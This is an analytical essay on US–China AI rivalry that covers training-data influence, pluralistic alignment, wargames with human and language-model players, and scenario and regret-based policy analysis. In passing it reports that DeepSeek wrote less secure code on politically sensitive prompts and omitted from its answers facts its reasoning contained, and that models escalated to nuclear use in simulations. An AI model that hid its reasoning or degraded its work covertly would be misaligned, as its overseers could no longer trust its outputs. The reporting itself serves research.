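In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace the influence of state media on language models to training data. They compared the Chinese part of a large public training set with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with that news, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came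 from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in the training set.

They then trained a small open model, Llama 2, on more Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. They also compared 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of their language, and found that models portrayed governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, but the training experiment shows one way it could arise.

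A state can therefore influence a rival's AI without hacking or regulating it, by publishing a lot of free text while independent newspapers charge for theirs. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional, but governments now have a reason to seek it.

Values can also pass from one developer to another. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official framing. Qatar could reasonably ask whether Google's choices persist in Fanar in the same way.

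### Obedience is a separate problem

An AI system can go wrong because it doesn't do what its developer wants, or because it carries out a developer's bad aims. Most technical safety research deals with the first problem and doesn't settle whose values the developer should choose.

Test results often reflect both deliberate choices and mistakes. When Kimi answers a question about Australia with party slogans, the slogans reflect values that Chinese regulators chose, but using them there is probably a mistake, because Beijing gains little from a model that cannot describe another country's foreign policy. CEIAS cites research by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 produced insecure code about 19% of the time. Mentioning a politically sensitive subject, such as Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%, even though the programming task had nothing to do with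 politics.

Censorship may also make obedience harder to check. Another study that CEIAS cites found sensitive facts in DeepSeek's written reasoning that were missing from its final answers. Training a model to leave out what it has worked out teaches it a behaviour that safety researchers want to prevent.

If researchers completely solved the obedience problem, each government could trust its AI to enforce its values, including as police who never refuse an order, which is part of the fear of lock-in. Under the break-even rule, this could also sharpen rivalry. For the two American officials who agreed about the risks, racing was worthwhile only above an enmity of one third. If better control methods cut the added risk of catastrophe from 10 points to 2, that threshold would fall to about 0.09. A government that only mildly disliked its rival would then have reason to race. Its enmity might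 also rise, because an obedient superintelligence would carry out the rival's aims more reliably.

The research is still worth doing, because a race that adds 2 points of risk is much less likely to kill everyone than one that adds 10. If both sides used reliable methods, they would also lose one reason to race, the belief that the rival is careless. But governments would still disagree about what an obedient system should do.

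### Three people and a leaflet

Several researchers have proposed ways to build AI for people with conflicting values. Asking an AI system to help write a leaflet urging people to leave their religion is enough to test these proposals.

A secular liberal says the system should help anyone, and should also help believers write a reply. A Chinese official may agree with the leaflet, since his party is atheist, but wants the state to decide who may campaign about religion. A conservative believer says the system should help nobody write it, because it could cost readers their salvation. (Plenty of real believers would defend the right to publish it.)

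In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the aim should be to find fair principles that people can accept from within their different moral views, rather than the one true moral theory. All three people might agree that the system shouldn't threaten readers or invent quotations from scripture, but those principles don't determine whether it should write the leaflet.

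Gabriel considers human rights as a basis for such agreement, but adopting them would mean accepting the liberal's answer. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the freedom to change one's religion. When the United Nations adopted it in 1948, Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because of that clause.

He also discusses John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Someone who might turn out to be a dissenter has good reason to protect dissent, so the system would probably write the leaflet. The believer can object that the veil hides the most important fact, that his religion is true. Setting that fact aside would require him to treat a sacred value as a preference.

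Researchers working on pluralistic alignment try to preserve the disagreement. In a 2024 paper, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe models that present the range of reasonable answers, models that users can steer towards a particular outlook, and models whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population. The first approach works well if the user asks whether it is wrong to urge people to leave their religion. It does not help with the leaflet, because the system must either write it or not. Matching public opinion is worse, since if a population were split 60 to 40 in favour of writing the leaflet, the system would write it for six users in ten, chosen at random.

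Steering is more promising. Buyl and colleagues also suggest models that consumers could tune after release. The liberal, the official and the believer would still disagree, but about who should control the setting. The liberal would be satisfied if each user could choose it, the official would want the state to control it, and the believer might want parents or his community to control it for the young.

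Voting is one way to decide. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, should guide AI alignment. The three people could each rank the possible rules about whom the system may help.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular liberal | Anyone | Those the state approves | Nobody |
| Chinese official | Those the state approves | Nobody | Anyone |
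| Conservative believer | Nobody | Anyone | Those the state approves |

The believer puts state approval last because an atheist government would then allow attacks on his faith while silencing his reply. "Anyone" beats "those the state approves" by two votes to one, "those the state approves" beats "nobody", and "nobody" beats "anyone". Every rule loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides whether the system writes the leaflet. If the first vote is between "anyone" and "nobody", "nobody" wins and then loses to the official's rule, "those the state approves".

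A cycle like this may not occur with millions of voters, but someone still has to decide who votes. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a model, then trained one on the result. The experiment was useful, but it covered only one country. In a worldwide vote of individuals, people in China, who cannot campaign freely, would cast about a sixth of the votes. Giving each government one vote instead would give Qatar as much say as India.

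Buyl and colleagues prefer to keep several models with different outlooks and to prevent monopolies. De Bie compares this to a free press, in which no newspaper is neutral but readers can choose between them. If one company refused to provide the leaflet, the liberal's user could get it from another. The official would block that second company's model in China, and the believer could use a model that suits his family, though he could not stop his neighbour from printing the leaflet. Each would get some of what they want, at least while several systems of similar strength exist. If one system gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that owner could decide for everyone.

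## What wargames show about AI rivalry

A wargame puts people in the rivals' positions and lets them invent their own moves, whereas the game theory models of the AI race give each state a few options and fixed payoffs. Several organisations have run wargames about AGI, and since 2024 researchers have also had language models play in simulated international crises.

### How an exercise works

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) traces wargames to Prussia in the late 18th century, where they were a safe way to teach military strategy. Later versions added diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyberattacks.

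A simple game about AI might have four teams: the American government, the Chinese government and an AI company from each country. The designers give each team a brief listing its resources and goals, some of them secret from the other teams. The head of the American company might want to avoid nationalisation, while the Chinese government might want to hide how few chips it has. Each turn could represent six months or two years. The teams negotiate and then tell the umpires what they will do, openly or in secret. If the Chinese team tries to steal the American company's model, the umpires might give it a 30% chance of success and roll dice. They then tell each team only what it would know, so the Americans may never hear about the theft.

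After the last turn, the players explain what they were trying to do and what they thought the others were doing. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) calls this review essential because the players' reasons matter as much as their decisions, especially in a game played only once or twice. For example, two teams may both have attacked, one because it wanted to dominate and the other because it mistook a safety test for preparations for war.

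Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped run crisis games during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. An analyst who models a choice between racing and pausing leaves out everything else a government might do. In a wargame, a player in the Chinese role might instead publish a stolen American model so that nobody has a lead, or offer jobs to American safety researchers who have resigned in protest. A game can also show an adviser talking a president out of a pause, which can't happen in a model that treats a country as a single decision-maker.

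A wargame doesn't show how likely its outcome is. In September 1964 American officials played Sigma II, a game about Vietnam in which bombing failed to make North Vietnam give in. The United States began sustained bombing the next year, with the same result. But one accurate game doesn't show how often wargames are right, and people are less likely to remember the games that were wrong.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

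In Intelligence Rising, players represent states, mainly the United States and China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Companies choose what to research and sell, governments set policy, and facilitators act as umpires. The designers tried out an early version at more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 people.

Facilitators ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024, and three of the facilitators later said in interviews that players tended to form blocs along national lines, with American companies siding with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing. This gives some support to models that treat each country as one player. However, a player told to run Baidu knows which government could close it down, and may think less about the reasons a real company has to resist that government. Moonshot, for instance, needs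 to rent computing power abroad, which gives it interests that Beijing doesn't fully share.

Losing sides also tended to attack the side in the lead to stop it from winning, as the theory of preventive war predicts for a state that expects to be much weaker later. But players have less reason to hold back than real leaders do, because nobody dies and nobody has to live in the country afterwards. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, warn that wargames give players a strong, unrealistic bias towards action. The games therefore show that people see the appeal of attacking the side in the lead, but the games probably exaggerate how often a government would do it.

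The facilitators also came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement that protects the autonomy and values of rival states. Such an agreement could let both sides accept limits on AI, without the Chinese Communist Party fearing that an American lead would end its rule or Americans fearing that China would one day censor their speech. By contrast, Amodei's 2024 plan sought to isolate adversaries.

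A state's enmity falls if it believes that its political system would survive a rival's success, and in the 2013 race model, lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise to leave its rival alone. In a wargame, the umpires may treat an agreement as binding, or the session may end before the winner can break it, so players can reach a settlement that real governments would not trust.

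All three findings come from three facilitators' memories of games with mostly Western players. People tend to remember dramatic games better than dull ones, and the facilitators' own judgement of what was realistic helped decide which strategies succeeded. Forty-three games are also too few to rule out unusual outcomes. An outcome that happens in 5% of games has an 11% chance of never appearing in 43.

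The shortage of Chinese players especially weakens the finding about autonomy. A Western player in the Chinese role has to guess which parts of China's political system its leaders would refuse to give up, and can let foreigners inspect Chinese data centres without facing objections from generals or party elders. The finding is a reasonable hypothesis, but games with players who know the Chinese system from the inside would test it much better.

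### RAND's exercises put only Washington at the table

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Girven, a member of the team, says it ran 52 sessions in about one year, using nine crisis scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so the average was at least 13 players per session.

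In these RAND exercises, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions that begin with an intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

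Players who thought that falling behind China was a greater danger than threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's programme or speed up the American one. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. This only roughly resembles the disagreement between the two officials in the break-even example, because Predd and colleagues didn't measure the players' enmity.

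Players also disagreed about what AGI would do for the country that got it first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players also had to judge whether a 12-month deadline was plausible and whether the American company really had AGI. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly, which is sensible given how OpenAI reportedly used the story of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" in 2017.

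The exercise doesn't test the assumption about China that most needs testing. No one plays the Chinese leadership, so players can't discover that Beijing has misread an American policy, or that its programme is a response to one. China's $200 billion is less than a third of what four American companies had announced for AI in 2026, and a Chinese player could have asked why Washington treated the smaller sum as the emergency.

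Other exercises in the series produced lists of what the government should prepare. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that players wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, list better biological surveillance, monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Washington could do most of this alone, which makes the advice practical. But because no other government is represented in the exercises, players have less opportunity to work out what they could offer one.

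In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, hosted a full day of similar exercises. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, calls its findings preliminary but urges governments to act immediately.

### Language models as players

A wargame with 13 busy officials is hard to repeat a hundred times. Language models can play hundreds of games in hours, so researchers have tried using them as players.

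In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models, including earlier versions of ChatGPT and Claude, run simulated countries. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in some runs they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues then compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their behaviour changed substantially depending on how the scenario was presented.

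Those models are now old, and many of the early tests involved a single decision or used very simple rules. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated longer crises between two nuclear powers, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. In every turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced.

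In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. In 16, at least one threatened a strategic nuclear strike. "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them. The mildest action they took was to return to their starting positions, in about 7% of choices.

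GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually by showing restraint while its opponent advanced. When the scenario set a final turn, it escalated much further and won six of eight games. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from the open-ended ones in other ways, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. A government that expects its rival to finish AGI by a certain date may feel that it faces a deadline too.

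The game's rules explain part of the aggression. In each turn, the side that chooses the more escalatory action gains territory, and a large enough gain wins outright. A player that concedes therefore loses territory even when a real leader would be wise to concede. The game also has random accidents that can make a nuclear-level action up to three steps more extreme, but never milder. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises this rule. Of the three times a model reached all-out nuclear war, Gemini chose it once, and the other two were accidents that escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2.

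League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result. They had AI players act for two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, and again when the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. These players wrote their own moves, while those in Payne's game picked from a menu, and the analysts ran each version only a few times. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered.

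Panda and Reddie suggest another cause. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a war. If this were the whole explanation, models should also escalate when nobody gives them a goal, and League and Dawson's players did not. Their result is too small to settle the matter, but it is a reason for designers to be careful about what they tell human players. Ordering the American team to "win the AI race" may produce the hostility that the game is supposed to study.

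Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models provide data about models but little evidence of how people would behave. League and Dawson agree, but expect people to make future decisions with AI advisers. If Washington and Beijing both consult such advisers in a crisis, a model's tendency to escalate would matter even if no human shared it.

### Can a model play a believer?

Payne's game includes a rough test of whether a model can represent an ideology. One of its two leaders, Premier Beta, is an experienced party leader of humble origins who combines practical calculation with "ideological fervor". The setting is based on the early Cold War, and the premier closely resembles Khrushchev. All three models played both the premier and his opponent, a cautious young president.

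The models kept their own styles whichever leader they played, so knowing which model was playing helped predict a game more than knowing the leader's biography. They did pick up the premier's vocabulary, and Gemini wrote about refusing to be intimidated by "imperialist" hegemony. But in another game Gemini wrote that it could "separate my public ideological fervor from my private pragmatic calculations", treating the ideology as a performance. Some real leaders may do the same, but a model that always does so can't help an analyst tell sincere leaders from cynical ones.

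The brief was partly to blame, because it lists ideology among the premier's main concerns without saying what he believes, what he would refuse to trade or what he thinks his rival wants. Still, no model playing the premier made even a minimal concession, whereas the real Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962 in return for an American promise not to invade and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

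Lamparth and colleagues told language models to simulate wargame players with particular backgrounds and attitudes, including "pacifist" and "aggressive sociopath", and found no significant difference in the decisions. Newer models may do better, but if a model plays a pacifist and a sociopath the same way, there is little reason to trust its portrayal of a devout ayatollah or a committed communist.

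Better instructions may not be enough, because a leader's public statements are a poor guide to private decisions. Panda and Reddie point out that governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter others, while the doubts that officials express privately rarely reach the training data. A model playing China's leader has the same problem, since it can draw on many party speeches but few records of what Politburo members say to each other. Using a Chinese model would not solve this, because its developers have trained it to give answers that regulators will accept.

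Models can also repeat history when they should be responding to the game. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, League and Dawson found that France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They also ask whether prompting a model in Mandarin or Russian would make it escalate more or less. This is worth testing because Waight and colleagues found that models describe some governments more favourably in those governments' languages.

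The experiments on sacred values could provide a stricter test. Researchers could tell a model to answer as a West Bank settler who considers giving up land unthinkable, then offer the peace deal with and without the billion dollars a year. A model that represents the settler well should give angrier answers when the money is added, as the absolutists did. Since the original study is probably in the training data, researchers would also need to try an invented people and holy place to check that the model is not just repeating the result.

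### Designing the rival's role

A better way to represent a rival is to give the role to someone who has studied that government for years and reads its language. An expert on the Chinese Communist Party would know which promises a general secretary could make alone and which would need support from the army or the rest of the leadership. Such experts disagree with each other, and many of those available to a Western organisation live in the West. Two experts with different views could each play the role in separate sessions, which would show how much the outcome depends on the player's view of China.

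Umpires have to be willing to let the rival succeed. In Millennium Challenge, an American exercise in 2002, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy forces. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, and his surprise attack sank 16 ships. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do for the rest of the exercise. They wanted to test other things, but the restrictions also meant that the American side no longer faced the same opposition that had just beaten it.

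A written value profile helps both expert and non-expert players. It should cover the rival's interests, values and beliefs separately, and identify which values the player may never trade. The table uses invented details to contrast a vague brief for playing a Chinese leader with a more useful one.

| | Vague brief | More useful brief |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | Make the country strong | Keep the economy growing and end dependence on foreign chips |
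| Values | Committed to the party's ideology | Will never let foreigners decide which AI China may develop |
| Beliefs | Distrusts America | Sees a 60% chance that America would use AGI to end party rule |
| Room to bargain | Unknown | Would delay a large training run for a year in return for chips |
| Domestic limits | Unknown | Would lose the army's support if inspectors entered a military site |

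A player with the second brief could accept a shared limit on training but reject one that Washington had the right to change. Because the brief states a definite figure, the designers could also lower the 60% to 20% in the next session, keep everything else the same and see whether the Chinese player is more willing to pause.

Two tabletop exercises by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, show why wargames are easier to compare when they differ in only one way. In the first, an unusually competent American government that feared losing control of AI led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent government that feared losing control, but it also found American dominance unacceptable, and the AI systems won easily. A player who took part in both thought China had much less leverage than the United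 States, which would be an important result if it held up. But the second exercise also drew the AI's goals at random, and some of the possible goals were hostile to people, so an unlucky draw could have contributed to the outcome.

Even if the designers change only one assumption, they need enough games to rule out chance. Suppose the teams go to war in six of ten games with a fearful Chinese leader and in three of ten with a less fearful one. If the leader's fear made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about a quarter of the time. With the same proportions in 100 games of each version, it would appear less than once in 10,000 times.

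Few organisations could arrange 200 games with senior officials. Language models could play that many, but a biased model will repeat its bias in every game. League and Dawson propose a few hundred games with one fixed version of a model and one scenario, varying whether the players have assigned goals and whether they choose from a menu. That would help explain why their result conflicts with Payne's, but it would not show how a Chinese official would react to the same change.

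Models can still make human games cheaper to run. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to write scenarios, prepare answers to questions players may ask, and search the notes for moments when a player's decision didn't match their stated reasons. Models could also help players think through a rival's possible responses. If this lets officials play two more sessions a year, the organisers could use one to have the Americans play China and ask them what they would need to hear from Washington before agreeing to a pause.

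## How to test a strategy against different rivals and futures

Each session of a wargame follows a single course of events, and few organisations can run enough sessions to try a policy against every kind of rival. Scenario analysis covers more possibilities because an analyst works through them on paper. RAND researchers first developed it in the 1960s, according to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019). The analyst chooses a few uncertain conditions, combines them into possible futures, discards any that contradict themselves and tests each policy in the rest.

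The most important step is choosing which conditions to vary. *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends picking those that are both important and uncertain. An analyst studying a six-month American pause can treat the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power as fixed, because it is important but very unlikely to end within six months. The analyst would vary whether Chinese developers pause too, which is both important and uncertain.

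Suppose the analyst chooses three conditions: whether Chinese developers pause, whether they start four or nine months behind, and whether Beijing can make them obey. That gives eight futures. If Beijing can't make its companies obey, they probably won't all pause, so the analyst discards the two futures in which they do. In four of the remaining six, America is still ahead when its pause ends. It loses its lead in the two where Chinese developers start four months behind and keep working. In one of these, Beijing could have stopped its companies, and an American offer might have persuaded it to. In the other, a deal would have achieved nothing because Beijing couldn't have enforced it.

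The analyst did all this without estimating how likely any future is. That is an advantage if, as *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues, neither experts nor forecasters predict AI reliably. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it improbable. The report adds that a 20% forecast of some event does little to help an official judge whether a particular policy would change that probability. Language models drafted most of the report, and people checked it.

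### Eight worlds

In their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) apply this method to American strategy. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. They describe eight possible worlds by combining two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will advance to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether or not China is racing to the frontier.

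| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main American policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Races | Mobilise industry, tighten chip controls, seek mutual restraint |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Doesn't race | Protect the lead and slow down for safety |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Races | Race defensively and strengthen defences at home |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | Doesn't race | Weigh holding back against using a brief lead |
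| 5 | No | Hard | Races | Fund research and spread American systems early |
| 6 | No | Hard | Doesn't race | Work on safety and share the gains |
| 7 | No | Easy | Races | Compete to spread AI systems abroad |
| 8 | No | Easy | Doesn't race | Make American systems the default for industry |

A policy can be right in one world and wrong in another. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as enforcement allows. In World Seven, they think controls would do less good and might hurt American companies competing for foreign customers. A pause by America alone would be fairly comfortable in World Two. In World One they suggest a mutual restraint agreement instead, but expect it to be fragile, because each side could gain by breaking it and neither could easily check on the other.

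Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each proposal there, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds. Officials should also ask which policies they could reverse if they turned out to be in a different world, because one world can turn into another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if America reached superintelligence in World Two, China would start racing "overnight".

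The question about China covers what China does but not why. China belongs in World One whether it races out of fear or to dominate, but it might keep a restraint agreement in the first case and use it to catch up in the second. The three questions also don't cover whether people could control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding that question if superintelligence comes within reach, but anyone considering a pause needs to ask it now, because the risk of losing control is the main reason to pause.

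The Cairo Review essay on chip controls names Sullivan as a prominent believer in "choke point technologies", the thinking behind those controls. Because he has that record to defend, his admission that the controls could backfire in World Seven is more persuasive.

RAND's eight AGI scenarios differ in whether development and ownership are centralised or decentralised. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 differ in how well America protects its lead. The Chinese government is much the same in both, so an official who used only those two would never test a policy against a China with other aims.

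### Fifteen million futures

General morphological analysis can handle many more than three questions. An analyst splits a problem into dimensions, lists the possible conditions in each, and then forms every combination of one condition per dimension. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses 14 dimensions, including the speed of progress, the region where advanced AI first appears and the kind of race. Each has three or four conditions, which gives 15,116,544 combinations.

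Nobody can read 15 million scenarios, so analysts check whether conditions can occur together, two at a time. If one dimension has three conditions and another has four, ruling out a single pair between them removes a twelfth of all the combinations, or about 1.26 million. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of the far future, applies this method on a small scale. It scores each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and keeps only those scoring 2 or 3, which eliminates eight of the 20 pairs. People made the decisions, with a language model supplying arguments.

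Kilian and colleagues then surveyed people who work on AI and its risks, and received 79 responses on how likely each condition was and 42 on its impact. On a scale of 0 to 100, an arms race scored 67 for likelihood and 86 for impact, while international cooperation scored 37 and 13. Respondents rated each condition separately, and the likelihood scores for the four kinds of race add up to 216, so the scores aren't probabilities. But respondents did consider an arms race much more likely than cooperation.

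The next step is harder to defend. To score a pair of conditions, Kilian and colleagues average the two scores. Human-level AI scored 51 for likelihood and a competitive transition scored 55, so the pair gets 53. If these were probabilities of independent events, both would happen only 28% of the time. (The paper also reports 1,120 remaining pairs, although 47 conditions can form only 1,081 different pairs, so it may count some of them twice.)

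A computer program grouped the pairs by score, and Kilian and colleagues wrote four futures from the groups. In the mildest, countries turn inward and advanced AI is more than 40 years away. In the most dangerous, an arms race and a sudden jump in capability produce advanced AI outside the West within 20 years. These futures are useful prompts for discussion, but two conditions can appear in the same future because respondents gave them similar scores, even if neither makes the other more likely.

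None of Kilian and colleagues' 14 dimensions covers what a rival wants or refuses to trade. They ask whether there is an arms race but not what each side hopes to get from it, so their futures can't show whether offering a pause would work.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, and they put competitive dynamics among the five most severe sources of harm over the next five years. They gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even after practical countermeasures, but competitive dynamics was not one of them. They therefore seem to think that policy can reduce the risk from competition.

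### Policies that do tolerably well in most futures

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) observes that researchers often develop scenarios and risk estimates separately. Robust decision making combines scenarios with calculation to find actions that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever happens, without requiring anyone to say which future is most likely. Lempert and Popper developed it at RAND from the early 1990s, while working on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies.

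An analyst uses a computer model to test a plan under a very large number of assumptions, then looks for what the failures have in common and changes the plan. For instance, the unilateral pause failed when Chinese developers started four months behind and kept working. A revised plan could end the pause early if America's lead fell below two months. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) used this method to plan a mix of munitions.

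Some choices are easy under this approach. Sarma and colleagues list investments that are worth making no matter when AGI arrives, including staff who can test AI systems, ways to track what those systems can do, and forums for talking to other governments. Racing and pausing are harder because each could go badly against some kinds of rival.

### Three policies and four rivals

Suppose American officials can race, pause alone for six months, or offer a mutual pause with foreign inspectors in each country's data centres. They believe that superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, but don't know which of four rivals they face:

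- A security-seeking rival builds AI because it fears America. It will keep to a mutual pause that makes it safer.
- An expansionist rival wants to dominate others. It will use an American pause to catch up and will cheat on an agreement.
- A rival bound by a sacred value will never let foreigners decide what AI it may build. It will react angrily to a demand for inspectors, but may slow down by its own choice if America does.
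- A commercially driven rival wants sales and will accept a pause in return for chips.

The officials score each outcome from 0 (catastrophe) to 100 (the best they can hope for). These numbers are invented.

| Policy | Security-seeking | Expansionist | Sacred value | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30 | 45 | 35 | 50 |
| Pause alone | 65 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Offer a verified pause | 85 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

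No policy is best against all four rivals. The officials can compare policies by regret, which is how far a policy's score falls short of the best available score against a given rival. Racing against a security-seeking rival scores 30 when the offer would have scored 85, so its regret is 55.

| Policy | Security-seeking | Expansionist | Sacred value | Commercial | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
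| Race | 55 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 55 |
| Pause alone | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| Offer a verified pause | 0 | 15 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The offer is the safest choice by this measure, and racing is the worst. But greatest regret doesn't account for probability, so a rival that almost certainly doesn't exist counts as much as a likely one. If the officials are willing to estimate probabilities, they can multiply each option's score against each rival by the chance of facing that rival, then add up the results for each option.

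| Chance of each rival | Race | Pause alone | Offer a verified pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 40.0 | 48.8 | 53.8 |
| Expansionist 70%, others 10% each | 43.0 | 25.5 | 39.5 |
| Sacred value 60%, security-seeking 20%, others 10% each | 36.5 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Each policy now ranks first once, although the scores in the payoff table haven't changed. Three officials could agree on every score and still recommend three different policies because they disagree about what Beijing wants.

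Officials may not need an exact probability to settle the argument. If the other three rivals are equally likely, racing beats the offer only when the chance of an expansionist rival is above 61%. An official who puts that chance at 20% and one who puts it at 50% should therefore both prefer the offer. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty*, recommends a similar approach to disputes about ethics as well as facts, which is to find out which views change the ranking and then look for actions that people with different views can accept.

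The tables also show how the offer could be improved. It does worst against the rival with a sacred value, because that rival objects to foreign inspectors. Suppose each government instead announced its own pause and the other checked from outside, for example by satellite. The scores might be 80, 25, 55 and 68. The greatest regret would be only 20, though this policy isn't the best against any of the four rivals. It does slightly worse than the original offer against an expansionist rival, because the checks are weaker, but much better against the rival that can't accept inspectors.

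Ranking options by their greatest regret has a flaw, though, because adding an option can reverse the order of the others. Suppose the list now includes sabotage, which scores 70 against an expansionist rival and very badly against the other rivals. Against the expansionist, the separate announcements now fall 45 points short of the best score and the original offer falls 40 short, so the original offer moves ahead with the lower greatest regret. Sabotage changes the order even though nobody would choose it, since its own greatest regret is far higher. Officials should therefore check whether a ranking depends on an option they don't intend to use.

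### Keeping a profile of the rival

The four rivals are simplifications, and a real government may fit several of them. A written profile of that government records what analysts know, how they know it and what would change their minds. Like a good brief for a wargame player, it separates interests, values and beliefs. It also covers internal factions and red lines (things the government will not do or accept).

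Words such as "likely" mean different things to different people, so each confidence rating needs a probability range. *Rank the Plausibility of Each Scenario Parameter*, a survey form for an AI scenario project, defines "very likely" as 80–95%, "somewhat likely" as 60–80% and an "even chance" as 40–60%.

One entry in the example below comes from a November 2024 meeting at which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Sullivan (2026) reports in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. The confidence ratings for the Chinese government are rough judgements.

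| Part | Entry | Source | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Use AI to raise growth | AI+ Initiative | Very likely | The state moves most chips to one AGI project |
| Value | The party decides what AI may say about politics | 2023 rules on generative AI | Very likely | Approved chatbots criticise the leadership freely |
| Belief | AGI is not close | Outside researchers' reading of policy advisers, 2025 | Even chance | A national plan sets a date for AGI |
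| Factions | Moonshot needs foreign computing power more than DeepSeek does | News reports | Somewhat likely | Moonshot trains its main model on Chinese chips |
| Red line | No AI decides to use nuclear weapons | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Somewhat likely | Evidence of automated launch authority |
| Red line | No foreign veto over Chinese AI | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Even chance | Beijing accepts foreign inspectors |

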